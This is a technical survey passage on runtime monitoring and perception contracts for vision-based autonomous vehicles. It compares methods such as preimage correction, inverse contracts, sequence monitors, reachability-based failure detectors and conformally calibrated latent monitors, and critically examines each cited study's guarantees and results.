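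All these figures refer to the distribution D from which the samples came. Suppose 5% of the test images have a low sun, one in five of these leads to a violation, and no other image does. The overall violation rate is then 1%. On a winter commute where half the images have a low sun, it would be 10%, although neither the network nor the contract has changed. If no situation is more than k times as frequent on the road as in the test, the violation rate can be at most k times as high. If a situation on the road never occurred in the test, such as heavy rain, no such k exists and this argument gives no bound.

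A vehicle's own motion also shifts the distribution. In the 2023 study, this shift raised conformance from 92.4% on the original samples to 98.6% in the simulated landings, and from 72.4% to 93.6% for the drone. Conformance could just as well fall if a system drifts into unfamiliar positions.

According to Peper and colleagues, nobody had studied perception contracts under a visual distribution different from the one used to build them. Their method replaces the contract with a probabilistic model. They divide the states into tiles and estimate an interval for the probability of each estimation error in each tile. A program then calculates the lowest probability that a whole run meets its requirement, over all values within these intervals. An average over single images cannot give this guarantee for whole runs.

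For a new environment, new runs with known true states are used to calculate the probability that the new error frequencies fall within the old intervals. This probability is the confidence that the old model still applies. If it does, a run succeeds with at least the probability calculated from that model. Wider intervals raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of success.

The test used a simulated agent that has to reach a point in a 12 by 12 area from noisy estimates of the point's position. In four trials without a shift, the confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten trials with shifted estimates, it was zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The cases were easy to tell apart because the comparison excluded small shifts for which the correct answer was unclear. The reported confidence is the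 median over all tiles, so up to half of the tiles could fit the model less well.

Newer controller design methods depend on the same kind of assumption. *VISION-SLS (2026)* plans a vehicle's path and designs its controller together, and accounts for perception being less accurate in some places than in others. On a small racing car with a lidar sensor, it achieved 100% safety, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds "given a valid overbound" on the perception error, but a change in weather can invalidate a bound that engineers calibrated on earlier data.

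## Monitoring when the true state is unknown

A contract monitor has to compare the network's estimate with the vehicle's true position and heading, which the vehicle doesn't know at runtime. For this reason, Miao and colleagues conclude that perception contracts cannot serve as runtime monitors, and Mitra and colleagues call them "limited for online or runtime monitoring". Mitra and colleagues explain that M(s) contains the safe estimates for the true state s, so a monitor that doesn't know s can't check whether the network's output is among them. Sayan Mitra is an author of both papers and of the 2023 paper that proposed contract monitoring.

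Astorga and colleagues limited their proposal to environments where someone can determine the ground truth, for example with special sensors that detect a vehicle's position and heading. An invariant monitor needs such an environment too, because V depends on the true distance and heading. One could compute V from the network's estimate instead, but the network's errors would then carry over to V. If the car is 1.5 m from the centre line and the network estimates that it is on the line, the computed V is zero and the monitor raises no alarm.

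The objection therefore limits where either monitor can run and doesn't favour the invariant monitor. A car with an instrument good enough to check twenty estimates per second could also steer by it, so contract monitoring is mainly useful on test sites, where one expensive installation can serve many vehicles that will later drive without it.

### When the reference measurement is wrong

Even on a test site, the "true" state comes from an instrument that has its own errors. If the instrument is accurate to 5 cm and 0.02 radians (about 1.1°), the V computed from its readings is within √(0.05² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.054 of the true V. An invariant monitor that must ensure V ≤ 1.23 can allow for this error by raising the alarm at 1.176.

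A monitor that compares V from one step to the next needs a much more accurate sensor. When the lane-tracking car is 1.2 m to the right of the line, is pointing 0.1 radians to the right, and acts on the estimate (0.9, 0.05) at 2.8 m/s, V falls by only 0.014 in one step. If one distance reading is 1 cm too low and the next is 1 cm too high, V seems to rise.

The contract monitor uses a single reading per check, and its sensitivity to error in that reading depends on the estimate. For the same car, the estimate (0.6, 0) breaks the invariant at 3.0 m/s, so the contract has to exclude it. But if the instrument reads a heading of 0.09 radians instead of 0.1, an error of about 0.6°, the estimate appears harmless at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. The estimate (0.9, 0.05) is harmless at this distance for true headings up to about 0.2 radians, so even a 5° error in the reading would not change the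 result.

The monitor can rule out false passes by accepting an estimate only if the contract holds for every true state within the instrument's error of the reading. It would then reject (0.6, 0) at a reading of 0.09 ± 0.02 radians, because the range includes 0.1. This stricter test also causes more false alarms.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use the same precaution in an extension of their ModelPlex method. They assume that each measurement is within a known distance Δ of the true value. Before deployment, engineers prove that with this controller, if every value within Δ of the current measurement satisfies the invariant, then every value within Δ of the next measurement will too. At runtime, the monitor only checks whether the model allows some value within Δ of the old measurement to change to some value within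 Δ of the new one. If the precaution holds at the start of a step and the check passes, the true state at the end of the step satisfies the invariant.

Checking measurements in pairs can miss a slow drift. Over n steps, the true value can depart from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), or 1.1 m for Δ = 5 cm and ten steps. To catch such drift, Mitsch and Platzer add an estimator that tracks which true values are consistent with all the measurements so far. In an invented example, the model requires an aircraft's speed to be constant, Δ is 0.1, and the measurements are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74. Neighbouring measurements differ by only 0.12, which measurement error could explain. But the first two are consistent only with speeds from 0.52 to 0.60, and the third only with speeds of at least 0.64, so the estimator detects the drift.

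This method suits a reference instrument with a known error bound, but not a neural network, for which nobody knows a reliable Δ. If a network tracks the wrong lane from the start, its estimates can be off by 4 m at every step and still describe plausible motion.

### Working back from the estimate to the state

Without a reference instrument, one can read a contract in reverse. M(x) contains the estimates that the network may give in state x. Its preimage contains the states in which the network may have given the estimate y:

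M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

If the network conforms to M, the true state is always in this set. For example, if estimates of the gap to the car ahead are never more than 5 m off, an estimate of 25 m means the gap is between 20 and 30 m.

Miao and colleagues use the preimage to correct the estimate. Their method selects the riskiest state that is in both M⁻¹(y) and the invariant set R, then steers or brakes as if the vehicle were in that state. In the example, the car would brake as if the gap were 20 m.

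The method needs a risk function J such that if J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), any command that keeps the system in R from x₁ also does so from x₂. The paper's theorem is that if the network conforms to M and J has this property, the corrected system never leaves R. This holds because the true state is in both M⁻¹(y) and R, so the selected state is at least as risky. The controller is safe under perfect perception, so its command for the selected state would keep the system in R from that state. By the property of J, the same command also keeps the system in R from the true state.

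The proof doesn't use correctness, the second half of the definition of a contract, which requires every estimate in M(x) to be safe to act on in state x. If M also had that property, the system would be safe without the correction. The method therefore inverts an error model rather than a full contract, and it is useful when M describes the network's errors accurately but some of those errors are dangerous.

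A suitable risk function is easy to find for gaps, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It is harder to find for lane keeping. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk with the distance from the lane centre, |d|, which is the same for a car 1.2 m to the left as for one 1.2 m to the right. Steering left helps the car on the right but endangers the car on the left. If fog makes the preimage wide enough to include both positions, no choice of riskiest state gives a steering command that is safe for both.

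Speed causes a similar difficulty. The risk function in their experiments combines heading, distance from the lane centre and gap, with weights found by trial, but ignores speed. Suppose a car can brake at 4 m/s² and is 51 m behind a stationary vehicle. At 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop and must brake hard immediately, while at 10 m/s it needs only 12.5 m and can wait. The function assigns both states the same risk although they require different commands. Unless the speed is known or nearly constant, the function therefore lacks the property the theorem requires.

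#### The driving experiments

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from a car ahead. LaneNet detected the lane, and YOLO, an object detector, found the other car. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six weather settings and three steering rules.

With perfect perception, the car finished all 54 scenarios safely. With the networks, it finished only the nine in clear weather safely. In the other 45, all in rain and fog, it left its lane or hit the other car. With the correction, the car still finished those nine safely, along with 33 of the 45.

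They had learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, recorded in 20 weather settings. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries with the same estimate return a range of possible states. In new scenarios, the resulting set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, but the theorem requires this in every case.

The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to this gap, because in each of them the logged true state was sometimes outside the set. This is plausible but not established, since at 91.2%, most drives of a few hundred steps would contain such moments, and the paper doesn't report how often they occurred in the 33 recovered scenarios. The steering rule also made a large difference. Out of 15 unsafe scenarios for each rule, the correction recovered all 15 with a simple geometric rule, 12 with a version of the Stanley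 controller and only 6 with a version of pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path. A rule can lead the car to positions where the set is less reliable, but it may also make the car less tolerant of a given error.

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the corrected car took 2.8% longer on average than a car with perfect perception, which suggests that the correction did not achieve safety by making the car drive very slowly. Most of the uncorrected runs ended in an accident or outside the lane, so they had no finishing time to compare with.

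### Inverse perception contracts

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had already learned a set of possible true values from data. Their inverse perception contract takes the vehicle's own state x and an estimate ŷ of an external quantity, such as the position of a landing pad, and returns an ellipsoid A(x, ŷ) that should contain the true value y. The contract's error is the probability that y lies outside the ellipsoid.

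A neural network computes the centre and shape of the ellipsoid. Its training objective penalises both missing the true value and large volumes. Without the volume penalty, the network could achieve zero error by always returning the whole space.

Their theorem bounds the error on new data from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2Nε²), it is at most

training loss + 12 · (L/α) · √(p/N) + ε

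where N is the number of training samples, p the number of network parameters, α a constant in the training objective, and L a measure of how sharply the network's fit can change with its parameters. The experiment used 5,000 samples, and the described network has about 10,900 parameters. The middle term is therefore about 17.7 · L/α. Unless L/α is below about 0.06, the bound exceeds 100% and has no content. The paper gives neither constant, so the evidence for this particular ellipsoid comes from the tests.

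The test vehicle was a small quadcopter with a camera. It had to shut off its motors inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box at the landing pad. The pad carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, and ordinary marker-detection software, not a neural network, estimated the pad's position. A motion capture system measured the quadcopter's state. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the motion capture system were not synchronised, so the software combined an image with a position measured at a slightly different moment.

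If the ellipsoid fitted inside the box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise, it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a baseline that treated every estimate as correct failed in 9 of 10. Each query took about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

The ellipsoid's reported error was 0.19% under the conditions of the training data. This suggests that misses were rare, although the figure can't come from a single test of about 300 measurements, the size given in the paper, since one miss in 300 would be 0.33%. When the researchers increased the lag of the camera images, with the same camera, marker and room, the error rose in steps to 11.05%.

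Landing also requires less of the method than steering, because the decision to land relies on one measurement. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.19%, the true state would fall outside the set at least once in about 53% of 400-step lane-tracking runs. However, the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small, and the error rate for those measurements may differ from the average over all measurements.

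Conformal prediction, a different statistical method, might give a more useful guarantee. It uses a separate calibration dataset to set the size of the region around an estimate, so that the region contains the true state with a chosen probability. Mitra and colleagues describe work in which this method gave a guarantee of 75% safety for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar readings.

### Monitoring the sequence of estimates

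The methods described so far depend on data about the network's errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) build their monitor without such data in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They assume that the network can output anything, and compute which sequences of estimates are safe given the controller and the vehicle's motion.

The example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway using TaxiNet, a network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. A simplified model divides the distance into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges (pointing left, straight and pointing right). At each step, the controller turns left, turns right or goes straight.

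The construction starts from a graph of every move the controller and aircraft can make under arbitrary estimates, with every violation leading to an error state. The algorithm then hides the true states and keeps only the estimates as labels. It works backwards from the error state to mark situations in which no later estimate could prevent a violation. Next, it merges all situations that the same sequence of estimates could have produced, and treats the merged situation as an error if any member is one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the sequences that are certain to be safe. The result is a small state machine that reads the network's outputs and raises an alarm at the first one that the assumption forbids.

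For example, suppose the aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is in the left band. The controller turns right, and the aircraft enters the right band pointing right. The monitor raises no alarm, because the aircraft is still on the taxiway. But the aircraft must then turn left immediately, and only three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so. If the network outputs "centre, straight", which would have been correct one step earlier, the monitor raises an alarm.

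The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 distance bands instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the construction takes about 82 seconds. The monitor is small because the model starts in a known position and moves without randomness, so the estimates determine every command, and the commands determine where the aircraft is. Each of the 7 monitor states corresponds to one position and heading that the aircraft can reach without a violation. In effect, the monitor calculates the position by dead reckoning, from the starting point and the commands since then, and never uses the camera as evidence of where the aircraft is.

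This independence from the camera is a drawback when the motion is uncertain. If the lane-tracking car could slip sideways by 1 cm per step in either direction, then after 100 steps, or five seconds, its position would be uncertain by a metre to each side. Because the monitor assumes that estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, it cannot use them to narrow this range. The set of allowed sequences shrinks as the uncertainty grows and can become empty. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, in general, hiding information from the monitor can only make the assumption stricter. If the true states are available from another sensor, the same construction gives a more permissive monitor. It also gives local rules for which estimates are acceptable in each true state, much like a perception contract.

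#### How often the alarm sounds

To measure how restrictive the monitor is, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and used the observed error rates in a probabilistic model of the aircraft. The monitored aircraft never violated the safety rules, but the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run became longer. It rose more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

Based on the error rates printed in the paper, the probability of an alarm within the first two steps is about 8% if the aircraft starts in the centre band pointing straight. The network's errors make it turn right about 29% of the time, which puts it in the right band pointing right. The next estimate then triggers an alarm with a probability of about 26%. The 8% also includes the rarer case on the other side.

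Within the model, these alarms would all be correct, because the monitor tracks the modelled position exactly and raises an alarm only when the next command would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The rising curve therefore also gives the probability that an unmonitored aircraft would violate the rules. It indicates a weakness less in the monitor than in the combination of this network and a very coarse model, in which one wrong turn moves the aircraft by a whole band.

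*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* proposes another way to monitor without the true state. The safety requirement is written in terms of a network's internal representation of the image, so there is no need to estimate a position. But the paper acknowledges that two images can be close in this representation and still differ in a way that matters to the requirement.

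### Confidence that the assumptions hold

Ruchkin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Engineers first prove that the system is safe under certain assumptions. A separate monitor for each assumption then uses recent measurements to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and a formula combines these probabilities. If the proof needs two assumptions and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest formula multiplies the two numbers and gives 0.72.

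Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that the assumptions hold in about 72% of the cases in which the output is 0.72. The main theorem states that the calibration error with respect to safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₃ is the calibration error with respect to the assumptions, while e₁ and e₂ bound the safety relevance of the model and of the assumptions, which is how often the system stays safe when they fail.

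They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. The mountain car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. Both controllers received noisy numerical measurements rather than camera images.

The mountain car could face either of two hills, and the safety proof covered only the less steep one. The monitor couldn't observe steepness directly, so it inferred it from the car's motion by checking whether the last six observations fitted the model. A contract monitor can't do this, because it doesn't check the motion. When the assumptions of the safety proofs failed, the mountain car reached the top in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in only 6%, so the assumptions were closely related to safety.

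Multiplying the two monitors' outputs predicted safety better than using either monitor alone. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case is rated higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The product scored 0.78 for the mountain car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle it scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66. These scores would be useful for an early warning but are too low for a final decision about safety, and the paper suggests using confidence as a warning "rather than a final arbiter of safety".

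The theoretical bounds are also loose. With the measured errors of the two mountain-car monitors, the bound for the product is at least 0.53, while the observed average calibration error with respect to the assumptions was 0.087. The bounds require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. A single cause that breaks both assumptions, such as a storm that disturbs the motion and the measurements, could violate this condition.

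One could apply the method to a perception contract by treating conformance to the contract as one of the assumptions. The output would then be the probability that the current estimate satisfies the contract, but calibrating it would still require recorded drives with known ground truth.

### Which methods still cover other speeds

When the ground truth is exact, a passed contract check also covers the other modelled speeds. Substitutes for ground truth keep this coverage to different degrees.

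| Method | Needed at runtime | Output | Guarantee depends on | Other modelled speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract check with an imperfect instrument | Estimate and reading | Pass or alarm | Error bound of the instrument | Covered |
| Verified monitor (Mitsch and Platzer) | Measurements and commands | Pass or alarm | Error bound and proof about the controller | Covered by the proof, not by the check |
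| Preimage (Miao and colleagues) | Estimate | Corrected command | Conformance and a valid risk function | Covered only if the risk function accounts for speed |
| Inverse contract (Sun and colleagues) | Estimate and the vehicle's own state | Set of possible true values | Data like those in training | Not addressed |
| Sequence monitor (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Estimates and a known start | Pass or alarm | Model of the motion | Covered if the model includes them |
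| Confidence (Ruchkin and colleagues) | Recent measurements | Probability | Calibration data | Averaged over the data |

The verified monitor passes a step if the step is consistent with some modelled behaviour. When the car is travelling at 2.5 m/s, a pass shows that its motion was possible at some modelled speed. The pass gives no new evidence about how the car would have moved at 3.0 m/s with the same estimate, so any assurance about that speed has to come from the earlier proof.

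The sequence monitor keeps the coverage. If the model allowed a range of speeds, the construction would track them all and reject any sequence that was dangerous at even one speed. The taxiing model has no such range, and adding one would make the aircraft's position more uncertain with every step.

The confidence method does not show how results vary with speed. A score of 0.95 could mean 95% at every speed, or 100% at the most common speeds in the data and close to zero at a rare one.

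An inverse contract contains no information about motion, but one could combine it with a perception contract. The monitor would accept an estimate only if the perception contract held for every true state in the learned set. Suppose the network outputs (0.6, 0) and the learned set contains distances from 0.8 to 1.2 m and headings from 0 to 0.1 radians. At 2.5 m/s, acting on the estimate preserves the relaxed invariant everywhere in the set. At 3.0 m/s, it does not preserve the invariant at the corner where the car is 1.2 m from the line and pointing 0.1 radians outwards. The combined monitor would therefore reject the estimate even if the car was driving at 2.5 m/s. A contract monitor with ground truth would do the same if the car were at that corner. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues build such a combined monitor.

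A pass would then cover the other speeds whenever the learned set contained the true state, but the set is learned from the network's past errors. On the road where LaneNet detected two lanes instead of three, if the monitor's training data contained no such mistake, every position in its set could be in the wrong lane, and it might pass the estimate. An instrument that measured the car's actual position would expose the error.

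## Monitors that predict failure of the whole system

An invariant monitor is a weak baseline for evaluating a contract monitor, because it measures where the car is but doesn't account for what the network will output next. A stronger baseline is a monitor that predicts whether the whole system will fail when it steers by its own perception.

### Computing the states that lead to failure

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) starts from a set of failure states, such as all positions off a runway, and computes that set's backward reachable tube. The tube contains every state from which the system, with its actual controller and perception, enters the failure set within a chosen time.

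For the lane-tracking car, one would place a grid over positions and headings, have a simulator render the camera image at each grid point, and run the network and controller on it. This gives a steering command, and so a next state x′, for every grid state x. Let r_k(x) be the smallest distance to the lane edge over the next k steps, counted as negative once the car is outside. Then

r₀(x) = 2 − |d|

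r_{k+1}(x) = min( 2 − |d|, r_k(x′) )

and the tube for k steps consists of the states where r_k is negative. The published method solves the continuous-time version, a partial differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi. It needs the network's output only at the grid points, so nobody has to write down a formula for the images.

Chakraborty and Bansal applied this to TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The aircraft taxied at a constant 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. The grid had 101 values each for sideways position, position along the runway and heading, which makes just over a million points. They also computed the tube for perfect perception, which lay inside the tube for the network. The states that are only in the network's tube lead to failures due to the network. Many of these states were near the runway's edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where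 the camera captures little of the runway. The unsafe regions of the lane-tracking car have the same pattern.

### A detector that needs only the image

Looking up a state in the tube requires the true state. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, avoided this requirement by using tubes to label training images. They computed 12 tubes with an 8-second horizon, covering three runways at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies. For each tube, they sampled 20,000 random states and rendered the corresponding images. They labeled an image a failure if its state lay inside the tube. They then trained a classifier on these labels, which needs only the current camera image at runtime.

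In tests at 5 pm on the same three runways and two new ones, the classifier's recall, the share of failure images it flagged, was between 90.3% and 97.4%. Mistakes clustered near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. The classifier also did poorly on yellow runway lines, which were absent from its training data.

Gupta and colleagues also tried labelling images by the size of TaxiNet's estimation error. Some large errors were harmless because the aircraft recovered, while some small ones led it off the runway, and no threshold fully separated the harmful errors from the harmless ones. Using disagreement among five versions of the network worked no better, because the versions sometimes agreed on a wrong estimate. These results support the premise of perception contracts that the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, but the study did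 not compare these methods with a contract.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates the tube and takes time of day and cloud cover as additional inputs. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline, but stayed on at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. From another starting state, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because TaxiNet could no longer make out the centreline.

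They also calibrated the detector with conformal prediction. The procedure takes n failure images that played no part in training and records the failure probability that the classifier assigns to each. It then sets the alarm threshold low enough that about a share 1 − α of these images would trigger it, with a small correction for the size of n. The guarantee is

Pr( alarm | the image is a failure image ) ≥ 1 − α

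for a new image that is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning roughly that it comes from the same source. For a target of 99.5%, the detector has to raise an alarm whenever the predicted failure probability is at least 1.9%.

| Averages over five runways in the evening | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a probability of 50% | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Calibrated on morning and night images | 99.2 | 89.8 |
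| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5 | 87.3 |

The middle row falls short of 99.5% because evening images, some from new runways, are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The higher recall also comes with more false alarms. On one new runway under overcast skies, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 70.1%. The guarantee applies to one image at a time, so it doesn't limit the chance of a miss during a whole run.

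In both studies, each alarm slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s. This reduced the tube from 25.75% of the state space to 18.24% in the 2023 study and 14.83% in the 2024 study. At the reported 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds even if every image raised an alarm, so some of the remaining failures may be due to the aircraft braking too slowly rather than to missed alarms.

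### What such a monitor gains and loses on the lane

Small constant errors do not accumulate in the lane-tracking example, because the controller corrects for the car's changing position. If the network always places the car 20 cm too far left, the car drives 20 cm to the right of the centre line. A larger persistent error can take the car out of the lane. Suppose the camera is misaligned, so that the network gets the distance right but always estimates the heading as 0.32 radians (18°) too far left. At 3.0 m/s, a car that starts centred and aligned moves 4.7 cm to the right in the first step. It leaves the lane after about 5.6 seconds, on its way to an offset of 2.21 m.

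With the relaxed invariant and ρ = 1.0, the estimates are in Γ at first, because no single step can do harm near the middle of the lane. The contract check first fails after about 1.4 seconds, when the car is almost a metre from the line. A tube with an 8-second horizon, computed with the misaligned camera, contains the starting state, so a monitor based on it could raise an alarm immediately.

In this example, the predictive monitor gains 1.4 seconds of warning. As long as the car moves as modelled, it can't detect a failure that the contract monitor would miss altogether, because the safety theorem guarantees that the car would stay in its lane if every estimate satisfied the contract.

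A whole-system monitor also raises fewer unnecessary alarms. The estimate (0.6, 0) from the earlier example violates the contract, but the car soon turns back towards the line even if the network keeps outputting that estimate, so the car's state is outside the tube.

The contract monitor has the advantage when the speed changes. At 2.5 m/s, the car with the misaligned camera settles 1.84 m from the line, still inside the lane. A tube for that speed doesn't contain the starting state, so a monitor based on it raises no alarm, even though the same error would take the car out of its lane at 3.0 m/s. The contract monitor rejects the estimates at either speed once the car has drifted about a metre.

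Adding speed to the state of the tube does not by itself remove this gap. The entry for 2.5 m/s would still be safe, so the monitor would also have to look up the same position and heading at every other speed. If an image detector's training data mixed several speeds, the same image could also be labelled safe at one speed and a failure at another.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses a sequence of images, which carries information about speed, to predict the chance that a system will be safe k steps later. It also gives an interval that should contain the true chance with a chosen confidence. The forecast is still about the run in progress, at the vehicle's actual speed.

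The tube also depends on the images used to compute it. If the simulated camera was aligned but the real one is later knocked out of alignment, the tube does not contain the new failure, and the image detector may not react to it either. A contract monitor with ground truth measures the perception error directly.

### Errors and disturbances at their worst

The detectors above learn which errors the network makes in each state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, instead allow any error within a bound. The controller π acts on the true state x plus an error e, and a disturbance w affects the motion:

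ẋ = f( x, π(x + e), w )

At every moment, the calculation uses the error e and disturbance w that bring the system closest to failure. The resulting tube contains every state from which some permitted sequence of errors and disturbances causes a failure, so a system that starts outside the tube stays safe under any permitted sequence.

For the lane-tracking car, the disturbance could be speed, free to take any value from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. The tube would then contain the starting state of the car with the misaligned camera, even if that car was driving at 2.5 m/s. If the car starts centred and aligned and the distance estimates are correct, no sequence of heading errors up to 0.29 radians over a whole run takes it out of the lane at any fixed speed in the range. The contract is stricter in some states. For an aligned car 1.2 m to the right of the line, it rejects a heading estimate that is 0.25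 radians too far left.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the taxiing aircraft, starting on the centreline with a horizon of 20 seconds. They took the error bounds from a test set of runway images and widened them until the proof failed. The controller was safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. It was unsafe with bounds that covered 99.7%, although other controller settings still worked. The proof holds for every error within the bounds, but the bounds come from a sample. At the 33 images per second that Gupta and colleagues report for TaxiNet, a 20-second run has 660 images. About two of them would have errors outside the 99.68% bounds if the errors were distributed as in the test set.

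For neural controllers, the method first computes bounds on the controller's output. The resulting tube may be too large, but it never omits an unsafe state. On a simulated rover, the tubes from NNV, an established verification tool, had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those from the new method. Random testing, by contrast, can miss unsafe states. For a different rover controller, simulating 10,000 runs from each grid state missed many states that the worst-case calculation identified as unsafe.

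This is an offline proof, but in the rover study, Lin and colleagues turned it into a rule for use while driving. In the dark, the bound on the rover's position error grows by 10 cm per second along each axis. Switching on the headlights resets the bound to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they computed how long the rover could drive without lights before the worst-case errors could bring it to a state from which even perfect perception would not prevent a collision. The rover switches on its lights before that time is up.

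### Monitors that read a learned representation

Other monitors use a network's internal representation of each image, which is a list of numbers. Machine-learning researchers call this representation "latent", but the word has a different meaning when it describes variables such as speed or wetness.

Some of these monitors carry out reachability analysis inside a world model, a network that predicts how the representation will change after each action. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) for each representation z, which is negative for failures. The value of z then satisfies

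value(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of value(z′) )

where z′ is the predicted next representation. This resembles the recursion for the lane, except that it assumes the safest action at each step instead of the actual controller's command. At runtime, a latent safety filter evaluates the representation that a proposed action would lead to, and substitutes a safer action if the value is too low. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out two limits. The filter can distinguish only what the encoder, the part that computes z, has kept, and a certificate for z does not automatically hold for the real system. If the encoder discards signs of a wet road, for example, the filter treats wet and dry roads alike.

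Other monitors check temporal requirements, such as "the gap ahead has been large enough for the last 16 steps". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) assigns each requirement a margin, which is negative when the system violates the requirement. The margin for "always" is the smallest margin in the time window, and the margin for "at some point" is the largest. Two requirements joined by "and" get the smaller of their margins, and two joined by "or" get the larger.

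They compare two designs. The rolling monitor predicts seven current quantities, such as clearances, from the last four images and stores them to evaluate the requirement. The semantic-basis monitor directly predicts 70 margins, one for each combination of quantity, time window, and "always" or "at some point". Both then need a correction for prediction errors:

1. For each recorded run in a calibration set with known true states, measure how far the predictions overestimate the true margins, relative to a fixed scale for each prediction.
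2. Keep one score per run, either the largest error at one random moment or the largest error in the whole run.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. At runtime, subtract this value, multiplied by the scale, from each prediction.

If the corrected predictions are no higher than the true margins, combining them with "and" and "or" can't produce a result that is too high. One calibration therefore covers every requirement in the family. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α all the resulting lower bounds are correct, either at a random moment of the run or throughout it, depending on the choice in step 2.

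In the first test, a simulated robot crossed a junction among pedestrians, with α = 0.1. The table shows results for the requirement that the front clearance has been sufficient throughout the window. The robot met this requirement almost all the time.

| Window (steps back) | Guarantee holds | Semantic-basis: correction | Certified safe (%) | Rolling: correction | Certified safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
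| 1 | at a random moment | 0.33 | 98.9 | 0.21 | 98.6 |
| 16 | at a random moment | 0.56 | 87.4 | 2.25 | 60.0 |
| 16 | throughout the run | 5.61 | 36.5 | 6.67 | 36.2 |

The rolling monitor performs worse with long windows because its correction must cover the worst error at any of the stored steps. Requiring a guarantee for the whole run worsens the performance of both designs much more. These figures use a correction specific to the one requirement, which is smaller than the correction shared by the whole family of requirements.

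Both monitors reached the guaranteed 90% on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but an average over all moments can hide failures at the dangerous ones. One requirement held at 96% of the moments. When it was violated, the semantic-basis monitor wrongly certified 31.9% of the moments as safe, and the rolling monitor 10.4%. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on failure images alone.

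*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines conditions with reference images instead of predicted quantities. An engineer supplies a reference image, for instance of a gripper holding an object, and the condition counts as true while the current image's representation is close enough to that of the reference. To choose the threshold, the calibration procedure finds, in each recorded demonstration, the largest distance among the frames where the condition is really true. With 40 demonstrations and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. With probability at least 90%, the monitor detects every frame where the condition is true in a new exchangeable demonstration.

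In a simple navigation task, this threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Recall matters more than precision when the reference image shows a danger, but when it shows a goal, the wider threshold makes the monitor report success too often. On five real robot recordings, the method's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL.

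### Changing the requirement is not changing the conditions

After calibration, an operator can use the monitor of Hoxha and colleagues to check a longer time window or a different combination of clearances without retraining it. *AnySafe* (2025) similarly lets the definition of failure change at runtime for latent safety filters. Each new requirement is checked on the run that the cameras are recording, whereas a perception contract has a fixed requirement but also covers conditions that did not occur.

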